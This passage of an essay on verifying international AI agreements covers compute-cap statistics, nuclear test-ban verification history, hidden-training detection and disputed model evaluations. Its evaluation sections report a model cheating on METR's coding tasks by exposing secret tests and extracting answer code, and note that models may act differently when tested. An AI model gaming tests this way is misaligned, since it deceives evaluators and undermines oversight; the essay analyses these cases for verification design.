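where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. A probably kept the cap, but not by a margin that would reassure B.

The 41 percent chance of a breach is based only on the panel's measurement. Some members might also want to use what they know about other runs. If those runs averaged 40 percent utilisation with a standard deviation of 10 points, combining this with the measurement would lower the chance of a breach to about 36 percent. B could object that other developers' habits should not count in A's favour, so the panel should report both numbers.

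What the compliance body does with 41 percent depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the chance of a breach, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed breach. If the body finds against A, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it clears A, the expected cost is p × M. Finding a breach is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M).

Two bodies can understand the same report correctly and still disagree about whether to find against A, because they weigh the possible errors differently. A body that thinks a missed breach is three times as bad as a false accusation should act when the probability of a breach is above 25 percent. One that thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed breach should require 90 percent. In this case, only the first body would find against A.

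The choice of cut-off effectively moves the cap, as the next table shows for A's cluster. The last two columns give the measured total above which the body would find a breach.

| Which mistake is worse | Cut-off | Standard error of 6 points | Standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed breach, 99 times | 1% | 6.8 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| Missed breach, 3 times | 25% | 9.1 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
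| Neither | 50% | 1.00 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| False accusation, 9 times | 90% | 1.18 × 10^26 | 1.06 × 10^26 |

Engineers have no special knowledge of F or M. F, the cost of a false accusation, includes sanctions on an innocent state and the risk that it leaves the agreement. M, the cost of a missed breach, includes whatever harm the cap was meant to prevent. MIRI's researchers, who fear human extinction, would presumably choose a cut-off near the top of the table, where even a run measured at 35 percent utilisation counts as a breach. A government that regards the cap mainly as a burden on its industry would choose one near the bottom. This disagreement is political, and A and B should settle it, along with the burden of proof, when they draft the agreement.

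Better measurement makes the disagreement less important, since the thresholds in the last column are much closer together. The body can also use more than one cut-off. A 25 percent chance of a breach might justify opening more of A's records, while sanctions might require 90 percent. The panel should report the chance of a breach, because reporting only "breach" or "no breach" would mean choosing the cut-off itself.

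### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

Something similar happened in the United States in 1977. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year under what people called the "whoops" clause. Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

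van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, a critical account of American policy, describe how the United States measured Soviet tests. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union recorded a magnitude M, and analysts converted it into a yield of q kilotons with a formula like those that had divided the scientists at Geneva in 1959:

M = A + B log q + correction.

The constants A and B in the yield formula had been fitted to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock beneath the sites weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so an explosion there looked larger than an equal one in Nevada, and analysts had to correct for the difference. American scientists already had evidence of this problem from a 1965 test in Alaska, which had a yield of 80 kilotons but which the Nevada formula put at 300.

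When the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Tests near the limit could therefore still look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still came out above the limit, but according to van der Vink and Paine all of them fell within the scatter expected from tests that complied with it.

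The accusers thought the correction was politically motivated. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons count as compliant. The Alaskan test shows that the formula was flawed, though the timing of the correction may have been convenient.

The panel's half-sized correction is the more useful warning for AI. By leaning towards high estimates, the scientists made missed violations less likely and false accusations more likely. Their measurement therefore included a decision about the standard of proof. If A's panel raised its estimate from 42 to 45 percent out of caution, the apparent chance of a breach would rise from 41 to 61 percent, and the compliance body might never learn that caution had caused the increase. Kyoto's conservative adjustments had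 a similar bias, but governments had agreed to it in published rules.

American officials also misused the uncertainty. They described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300, but did not add that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured that low. In 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the aim was to "verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union is complying". Since the United States could not do that, he said, a violation was likely. A hostile official could similarly misuse the estimate from A's panel, which has a 95 percent range of about 30 to 54 percent utilisation, by quoting only the upper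 figure.

Using several methods reduces random error. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within a factor of 1.5. But using more methods or taking more readings does not remove an error that affects all the readings alike. A thousand power readings from A's building would not help B if B had the wrong formula for converting power into utilisation. B would have to calibrate the formula on a run of known size.

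### Measuring the same explosions

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismometers with an instrument called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The administration claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. According to van der Vink and Paine, for yields near the limit, misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

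In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment disagreed with the administration, concluding that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. The study's advisory panel included university seismologists and a geophysicist from Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. The panel's balance did not stop administration witnesses, who disliked the finding's consequences, from calling the study flawed. When a congressional committee asked for their technical evidence, they supplied none.

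In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each observed a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. CORRTEX put the yield of the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test had conformed to the treaty. It thereby accepted measurement error as the explanation for the high reading, which the United States had been slow to do for readings of Soviet tests.

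The Soviet test followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used a different type of wave, recorded at four stations within 750 kilometres of the site, and estimated 118. Governments had disputed tests of this kind for years, but the two teams' estimates were within about 5 percent of each other.

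By February 1990 the United States had softened its charge from "likely" violations to the statement that "past evidence suggested" some. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification protocols that June. The Senate Intelligence Committee took written views from outside seismologists and arms control experts and wrote a classified report of over 100 pages on the protocols and related questions. The treaty was ready for ratification in December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the success of the joint experiment. Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics, because they think the long delay came mostly from American officials who opposed further limits on testing. The experiment probably removed a technical objection when both governments wanted an agreement anyway.

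The two sides could have removed much of it sooner. The original treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have shown how large the correction should be. But this requirement took effect only on ratification, and the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988. An AI agreement should require the parties to hand over calibration data when they sign it.

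### Calibrating a computing cluster

A similar experiment for AI might take a day. A would train an agreed model that held no secrets on its cluster while engineers from both states recorded token counts and power use. They would know the true FLOP count, so they could work out how power relates to utilisation in that building. Repeating this at several speeds and in several number formats would give them a curve. If this cut the panel's standard error from 6 points to 2, an estimate of 42 percent would mean a 25 percent chance of a breach. With a standard error of 1 point, the chance would be 9 percent.

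No rival states appear to have tried this. Relating a workload to its power use is still an open research problem, as Baker and colleagues noted, and the sensors would also need work. Calibration would go out of date much faster than it did in Kazakhstan, where the rock stays the same for thousands of years. A developer may change its chips, cooling or software several times a year, and each major change would require a new test.

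A would also have an interest in the result, because it runs the machines and might prefer them to look slow. B would want the test to show how fast the cluster can go. A mixed panel like the Iran deal's Advisory Board would suit the task, since B's engineer would want to find lost speed and A's could explain which gains were unrealistic. The 1988 experiment worked in much the same way, with each side's specialists watching the other's explosion.

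### Was it training at all?

Suppose A says it uses a second cluster only for inference, which means using a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions, but B thinks A is training a new model on it. The chip count and the power bill could be identical in both cases, so the panel would need evidence about the kind of work the cluster is doing.

Training and inference use chips differently. According to MIRI's summary of its 2026 research, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* presents a classifier, built by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, that recognises training from measurements such as memory use and power consumption, without reading what is on the chip. That would suit a state that runs military work on the same machines. Cloud companies hold similar evidence in their billing and performance records. Erben and colleagues note that these show how many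 chips a customer had and for how long, and how the network connected them. The records are less useful if A's developer owns the data centre.

The problem is harder if a government is trying to mislead the panel. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that a verifier could reliably classify work from power use and similar signals under those conditions. They think it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because it could then match known workloads with their signals on the same chips. This is the same kind of calibration used to estimate a yield, but here it would be used to tell whether the work is training.

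Even a good classifier would raise false alarms. If it mislabelled one hour in a hundred, it would flag about 22 hours of permitted work over 90 days, which B could present as proof of a violation. A panel would need to know the error rate on A's own machines, and it should treat an alarm as a reason to check the records for that hour.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Much of it consists of a model writing answers, just as it does for customers, and the difference is whether those answers are later used to change a model's parameters. A panel might have to trace where the answers went. It could compare A's stored models from before and after the period to see whether any had changed, but only if A handed over all of them.

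A treaty could prevent some of these disputes by limiting what the machines can do. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the flow of data between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside it and a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text out but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors could then check cables and switches instead of interpreting signals. However, the restriction would also make it hard for A to use the cluster for training that the agreement allows.

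### Was it the run that A declared?

A may declare a training run with an acceptable FLOP count, while B suspects that the declaration describes a different run. This matters if the agreement restricts methods or data as well as size. The evidence would be A's code, data and checkpoints. If the declaration is true, running the declared code on the declared data from one checkpoint should produce the next.

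The panel would not have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the steps is false and the panel checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 5 percent of the steps false, 59 checks would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. How long the checks take depends on the interval between checkpoints. Suppose the panel has 1,000 chips as efficient as A's. If A saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, the 59 checks would take about 12 days. If A saved one every 2.4 hours, they would take about 177 days. The inspectorate could choose at random, soon after each day's work, which checkpoints A had to keep, so A would not have to store thousands of them permanently.

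Those 1,000 chips would have to be somewhere that both states trusted. A would worry that B could steal the model there, and B would worry that A had tampered with the machines. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the infrastructure that states have yet to build. An independent panel would have the same problem, since it too would need machines.

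Recomputation may also fail to reproduce the original results exactly. Chips round their results, and different hardware or software setups can change the rounding. If the panel accepts approximate matches, a dishonest developer may be able to hide some changes within the accepted margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a 2026 paper by Naci Cankaya that MIRI summarises, shows that most of this apparent randomness comes from details of the setup that a developer can record. With those details, an auditor can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware. This result concerns inference, whereas training spreads each step over thousands of chips that constantly combine their results, so an exact match there would presumably require much more detailed records.

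The panel would also need to know that nobody had edited the evidence. In another 2026 paper that MIRI summarises, Cankaya, Jakub Kryś and others propose putting a device on a data centre's cables to make hashes of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. The hashes would go to a separate site and the data would stay with the owner. Months later, a panel could ask A for the data from a particular hour and check them against the hashes. This would help with the problem METR and Redwood's investigators had at OpenAI, where agents might have altered the message board before the company copied it.

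A successful check shows that the declared work took place, but the chips could have done other work as well. To address this, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Calibration would help here too. Suppose a joint test found that A's cluster could do the declared work at no more than 38 percent utilisation. At that speed, 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 83 of the 90 days. If the chips had spent the other seven days training at B's 50 percent, they would have added about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 9.0 × 10^25, so the panel could clear A without knowing what happened in those seven days.

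The calculation covers only the 30,000 chips that A declared. Erben and colleagues suggest checking indirectly for undeclared chips by looking more closely at any model that scores far better than expected from its declared computation, although a better algorithm could also explain the score. MIRI warns in its summary that developers can spread training over many small sites, and recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers in response. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024 still needed years of development, so a panel that met soon would probably rely mainly on A's logs and checkpoints and on interviews with its engineers.

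## Disputes about model evaluations: what experts can establish

A panel that estimates how many FLOP A used is estimating a number that existed before anyone measured it, because the chips performed a definite number of operations. A model evaluation has no such pre-existing number, because the score depends not only on the model but also on the instructions, software, tools and time the testers gave it, and on their rule for what counts as success.

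A FLOP total also stays the same once a run has ended, but a test score can rise later without further training if somebody finds a better way to use the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two of the company's researchers nearly tripled a finished model's score on a set of puzzle games by changing how the test software handled the model's memory. If A had promised to keep its models below a certain score, a discovery like this could have put it in breach in July with the same model that complied in June.

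Failed tests are also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, the testers know that it can, but a failure may mean only that they stopped it too early, gave it the wrong tools or phrased the task badly. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them. Tests can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has stayed below a promised limit.

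### Four questions in one dispute

Suppose party A has promised not to continue training any model above a certain level of ability, and party B says A has broken that promise. Their dispute will probably mix four questions, some of which experts can answer much more fully than others.

| Question | What would help to answer it | Can experts answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers run the test as they described it? | Code, settings and transcripts, or a rerun | Usually |
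| Was it the right test? | Inspection of the tasks and the scoring | Partly. They can find faulty tasks, but the states have to say what they wanted to limit |
| Did it reveal the model's full ability? | Further attempts with better prompts, better tools and more time | In one direction. They can show that a score was too low, but not that nobody could raise it further |
| Is the result too dangerous? | A judgement about acceptable risk | No. They can describe what such a model might let people do, and governments have to decide whether to tolerate it |

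Three disputes from 2026 show how much can depend on the middle two questions. None of them involved a treaty.

### Forty hours and three ways to score cheating

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the agents at OpenAI, estimates time horizons from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

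In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calls it cheating when a model gains points by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

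The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent, so the horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent, so the horizon must be longer than 20 hours. If the testers exclude the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds on three of six tasks, so the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

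METR's real results differed far more than that. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical promise by A to stop training any model whose 50% time horizon is above 40 hours.

| How the testers treat cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under A's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A complies |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Breach |
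| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Breach |

A and B could agree on every transcript and still disagree about whether A kept its promise, because that depends on the scoring rule alone. The rule matters more than the statistical error. The chance that the true horizon exceeds 40 hours is about 2.5 percent if cheating attempts count as failures, and roughly 75 percent if they are left out. The second figure assumes that 71 hours is the median and that the lower part of METR's range follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. A 75 percent chance of a breach would be enough for a compliance body that acts at 25 percent, but not for one that requires 90 percent.

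METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its test. A's limit has a similar problem, because if the longest tasks take a person about a day, anyone who reports a horizon of 40 hours is extrapolating.

The scoring rule should depend on what the states wanted to limit. If they feared models that break into computers, a model that finds a hidden answer key has shown some of that ability, and it would be odd to score that as a failure. But a shortcut that might take a person an hour is poor evidence that the model could do 20 hours of honest programming. METR's usual rule would also create a bad incentive under a cap, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score, which gives A a reason not to correct the cheating.

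The cleanest solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. That takes time, and the model may find another loophole. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the two states would have to agree on the wording too.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, but B would be unlikely to accept scores supplied by A. METR also cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information.

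### One model and two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each task, carries out the model's moves and determines what the model can remember. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, chose a plain harness to expose weaknesses and compare models from different companies on equal terms. Players get no instructions, and the score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people.

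In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the plain harness understated what its models could do. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48 percent.

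ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

The detailed scores show how easily a competent tester could mistake a poor set-up for the limit of a model's ability. On the standard harness, the model scored 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7 percent as ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort through the top three settings. A tester who saw those shrinking gains might well have concluded that the model would level off around 65 percent. But it scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's memory features and the reasoning effort set to "none".

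ARC Prize, which now publishes both scores, regards them as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models on the same minimal interface, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score seems more relevant to a limit on dangerous abilities, because anyone who misused the model would presumably use the settings that work best.

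But A's interests would be the reverse of OpenAI's. A company selling a model wants a high score, so it has reason to tell the testers which settings they missed. Under a cap of 80 percent, A would want a low score. It could defend the plain harness as the neutral choice and not mention memory settings known only to its engineers. Experience with commercial evaluations may therefore make this problem look easier than it would be under a treaty.

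People may also repeat a score without saying how the test was run. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9 percent figure to claim that the model "saturates" the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people then widely compared that figure with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. B's ministers could make such a comparison on purpose to exaggerate how fast A was advancing.

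### When the test itself is faulty

Experts can reach firmer conclusions when the dispute is about the quality of the tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, a model has to make a requested change to a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Leading models went from solving 23.3 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken.

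OpenAI began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the set. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the automated analysis, and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent of the set. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real number could be higher.

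The flaws distort scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so they reject correct work. Others check so little that unfinished work passes. The two reviews differed most on these lenient tests. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agent review did so in only 4.1 percent. The engineers' results therefore give more reason to suspect that models' scores were too high.

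Suppose A had promised not to release a model that scores above 75 percent, and its model scored 80.3 percent by solving 587 of the 731 tasks. Without the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, 482 remain. A's model may have solved anywhere from 338 to all 482 of those, for a score between 70 and 100 percent. The audit alone could not establish whether A had kept its promise. With the result for each task, a panel could calculate the corrected score in an afternoon, provided that A and B had agreed on who decides which tasks are broken.

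### Testing together

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test models, each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trying to get the same result. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports two disagreements between the three institutes.

On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9 percent and the United States team scored it at 96.4 percent. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

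On a reading test, the United States got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The teams shared their logs and found that the gap came from differences in effort, not from a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. The gap remained, and the institutes concluded that the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test. A and B would probably have both kinds of disagreement. Their engineers could resolve one like the mathematics gap in days, but one like the reading gap would continue until the two states agreed on how much effort testers should make.

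In the network's third exercise, testers from Britain, the EU and Australia studied which settings matter by running two models on two sets of hacking tasks. They agreed on the same starting conditions, including ten attempts at each task, and then varied one setting at a time. The results came out on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

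Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found, somewhat to their surprise, that most of the changes made little difference to the success rate. The choice of test mattered most. In one comparison, the stronger model averaged 67.5 percent on one set of exercises and 10.5 percent on the other, so whether A complied with a 50 percent limit would depend on which set the treaty named.

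The rule for counting repeated attempts could matter almost as much. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not all. An average gives a task solved once in ten attempts only one tenth of the credit. If the concern is an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works, a single success should probably count in full.

UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the success rates may be too low. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. Using models to grade a disputed test would be quick, but at those rates of disagreement A or B could easily reject the result.

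Seah and colleagues report that the first model's performance fell as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, and their detailed figures support this. The British summary attributes the fall to the second model instead. This error did no harm in an exercise about methods, but A's government would prominently quote a similar one in its reply to an adverse finding.

Nobody in these exercises had much reason to resist a correction. No Chinese institute took part, the published aim was to improve methods, and anyone could download the models used in the mathematics, reading and hacking tests. The exercises show that evaluators in different countries can find out why their results differ, but not that rivals would accept the explanation if one of them stood to lose by it.

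### American tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models, which is the closest thing to one rival testing another. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models released only about two months before it.

CAISI took two precautions that a treaty panel should copy. It committed to its tests before it saw the results, so nobody could fairly accuse it of choosing the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's figure on one of the company's tests, which used difficult science questions. This suggests that CAISI had set up the model correctly and that the disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests.

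The individual scores support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on those science questions, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The gap was wider on CAISI's hacking test, where DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32 percent against 46, and on a programming test called PortBench, where it scored 44 against 60. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so a different weighting would probably have changed the eight-month figure.

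CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the tasks, but it also keeps DeepSeek's engineers from checking them for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. If B tested A's model this way, A would have to trust secret tasks written by a hostile examiner.

British and American evaluators published a similar comparison in July. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models, which the evaluators did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

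There seems to have been no official Chinese reply to either set of results. The day before Shen's article appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing" trade and technology (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*), but he was answering a White House official's claim that Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model, not the test scores. It is also easier not to reply when nothing depends on the result. Under a cap on ability, China might have welcomed an American agency's announcement that Chinese models were weaker than their developers claimed.

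### Protocols fixed in advance

The institutes in the 2024 exercise suggested registering test plans before testing starts. For A and B, such a plan would specify the tasks, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, and how to handle cheating and faulty tasks. If the 40-hour promise had included a rule that testers must close any loophole and repeat the task, neither state could have waited for the results and then argued for the rule that suited it.

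A plan can go out of date quickly, though. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. If A and B had written SWE-bench Pro into a treaty that spring, they would have had a discredited test by summer and would have needed each other's consent to replace it.

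They would do better to set a procedure for choosing tests. A standing body could maintain a list, have outside engineers audit it every few months, and replace tests that have become too easy or are found to be faulty. Changes would apply only to models tested afterwards, so that nobody could use them to reverse a result. This job suits a standing body much better than an ad hoc panel, which would not exist until a dispute had started. But the engineers who chose a test should not rule on a complaint about it, for the same reason that a panel should not recommend the FLOP limit it enforces.

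Some of the tasks would have to stay secret, because A could train its model to fail the ones it knew about. The secretariat could give both states a hash of the secret tasks when it adopted them and reveal the tasks after the dispute. Both states could then check that nobody had changed the tasks and look for faults in them, although a retest would need new tasks.

A protocol should also not limit how hard the testers may try. If A and B had adopted only ARC Prize's standard harness, they would have ruled out the settings that produced 99.9 percent. A safer protocol would fix the scoring rule and a minimum level of effort, and let either side propose better settings at any time.

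### Letting B try to raise the score

Partisan experts may be more useful here than in any other part of verification. Bias can go undetected when seismologists or engineers estimate a quantity, but a success on a test is easier to check. If B's engineers get A's model to complete a 50-hour task, A's engineers can replay the transcript and look for cheating, leaked answers or help from a human. Partisanship also gives B's engineers a strong reason to keep trying after a neutral tester would have stopped, and A's engineers a strong reason to look for flaws in any success.

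B's nominees could try to raise the score while A's nominees checked each success. An independent panel would rule on the disputed ones, because the two sides could otherwise argue indefinitely about whether a trick was legitimate. The panel would also need to find out which settings A uses in its own products. A's engineers are the people most likely to know these settings, but they are unlikely to volunteer them. Evaluators with the kind of access that Charnock and colleagues recommend could look them up.

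A would have good reasons to refuse. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version that OpenAI calls "railfree". Testers want versions without safeguards because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. Few governments would hand such a model to a rival's engineers, even for a week. A might agree if the testing took place in its own building, on machines with no outside connection, and its staff could read every prompt.

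If A still refused, an independent panel could hire engineers from third countries and pay them a bonus for each task they got the model to solve honestly. The engineers would have something like B's motivation without working for B. They would know less about A's model than A's own staff, so the panel should report how many hours they worked and whether the score was still rising in their last few days.

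ARC Prize spent about $17,000 to $50,000 on each of its runs with GPT-6 Astra, so a treaty secretariat could afford to try a dozen harnesses.

A rerun by a third team can show whether the original testers did what they said they did, but not whether they chose a good test, because a team that runs the same broken tasks will get the same misleading score. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, describes one such rerun in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It checked its set-up for SWE-bench Pro by reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4, and found and fixed several problems in the testing software.

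An independent panel or the parties' own experts could report, at most, the highest verified score, the effort it took, and why they think more effort would or would not have raised it. Neither group could show that nobody will ever get better performance from A's model, or say whether 40 hours was the right limit.

### When the results still conflict

The agreement needs a rule for cases in which the testers can't reconcile their results. One option is to use the highest verified score, because a genuine success shows that the model can do the task, however many times a less skilful team has failed at it. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra would score 99.9 percent, whatever the standard harness had shown. B could not win just by reporting a high score, since A's engineers would have checked each success counted in it.

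Averaging the scores would be a mistake. The average of 62.7 and 99.9 is 81.3 percent, which doesn't describe the model's performance under any conditions. A could also lower the average by commissioning additional weak tests.

The highest-score rule would not have settled METR's case. The 270-hour figure relies on cheating, so it is not a verified score. The 71-hour estimate has an interval from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. The states would need a second rule for tests that produce no robust result. If A could continue training after such a test, it would gain from making its models hard to test, but B would gain from disputing every result if A had to stop.

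Falling back on FLOP would avoid some of this. Scher and colleagues set their treaty's FLOP limits low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. A and B could adopt a similarly cautious default limit. While a test result was in dispute, A could continue training up to a fixed amount of further computation, perhaps 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and would then have to stop until the testers had a usable result. At 45 percent utilisation, B's original figure, A's cluster would use up that allowance in a little over four days.
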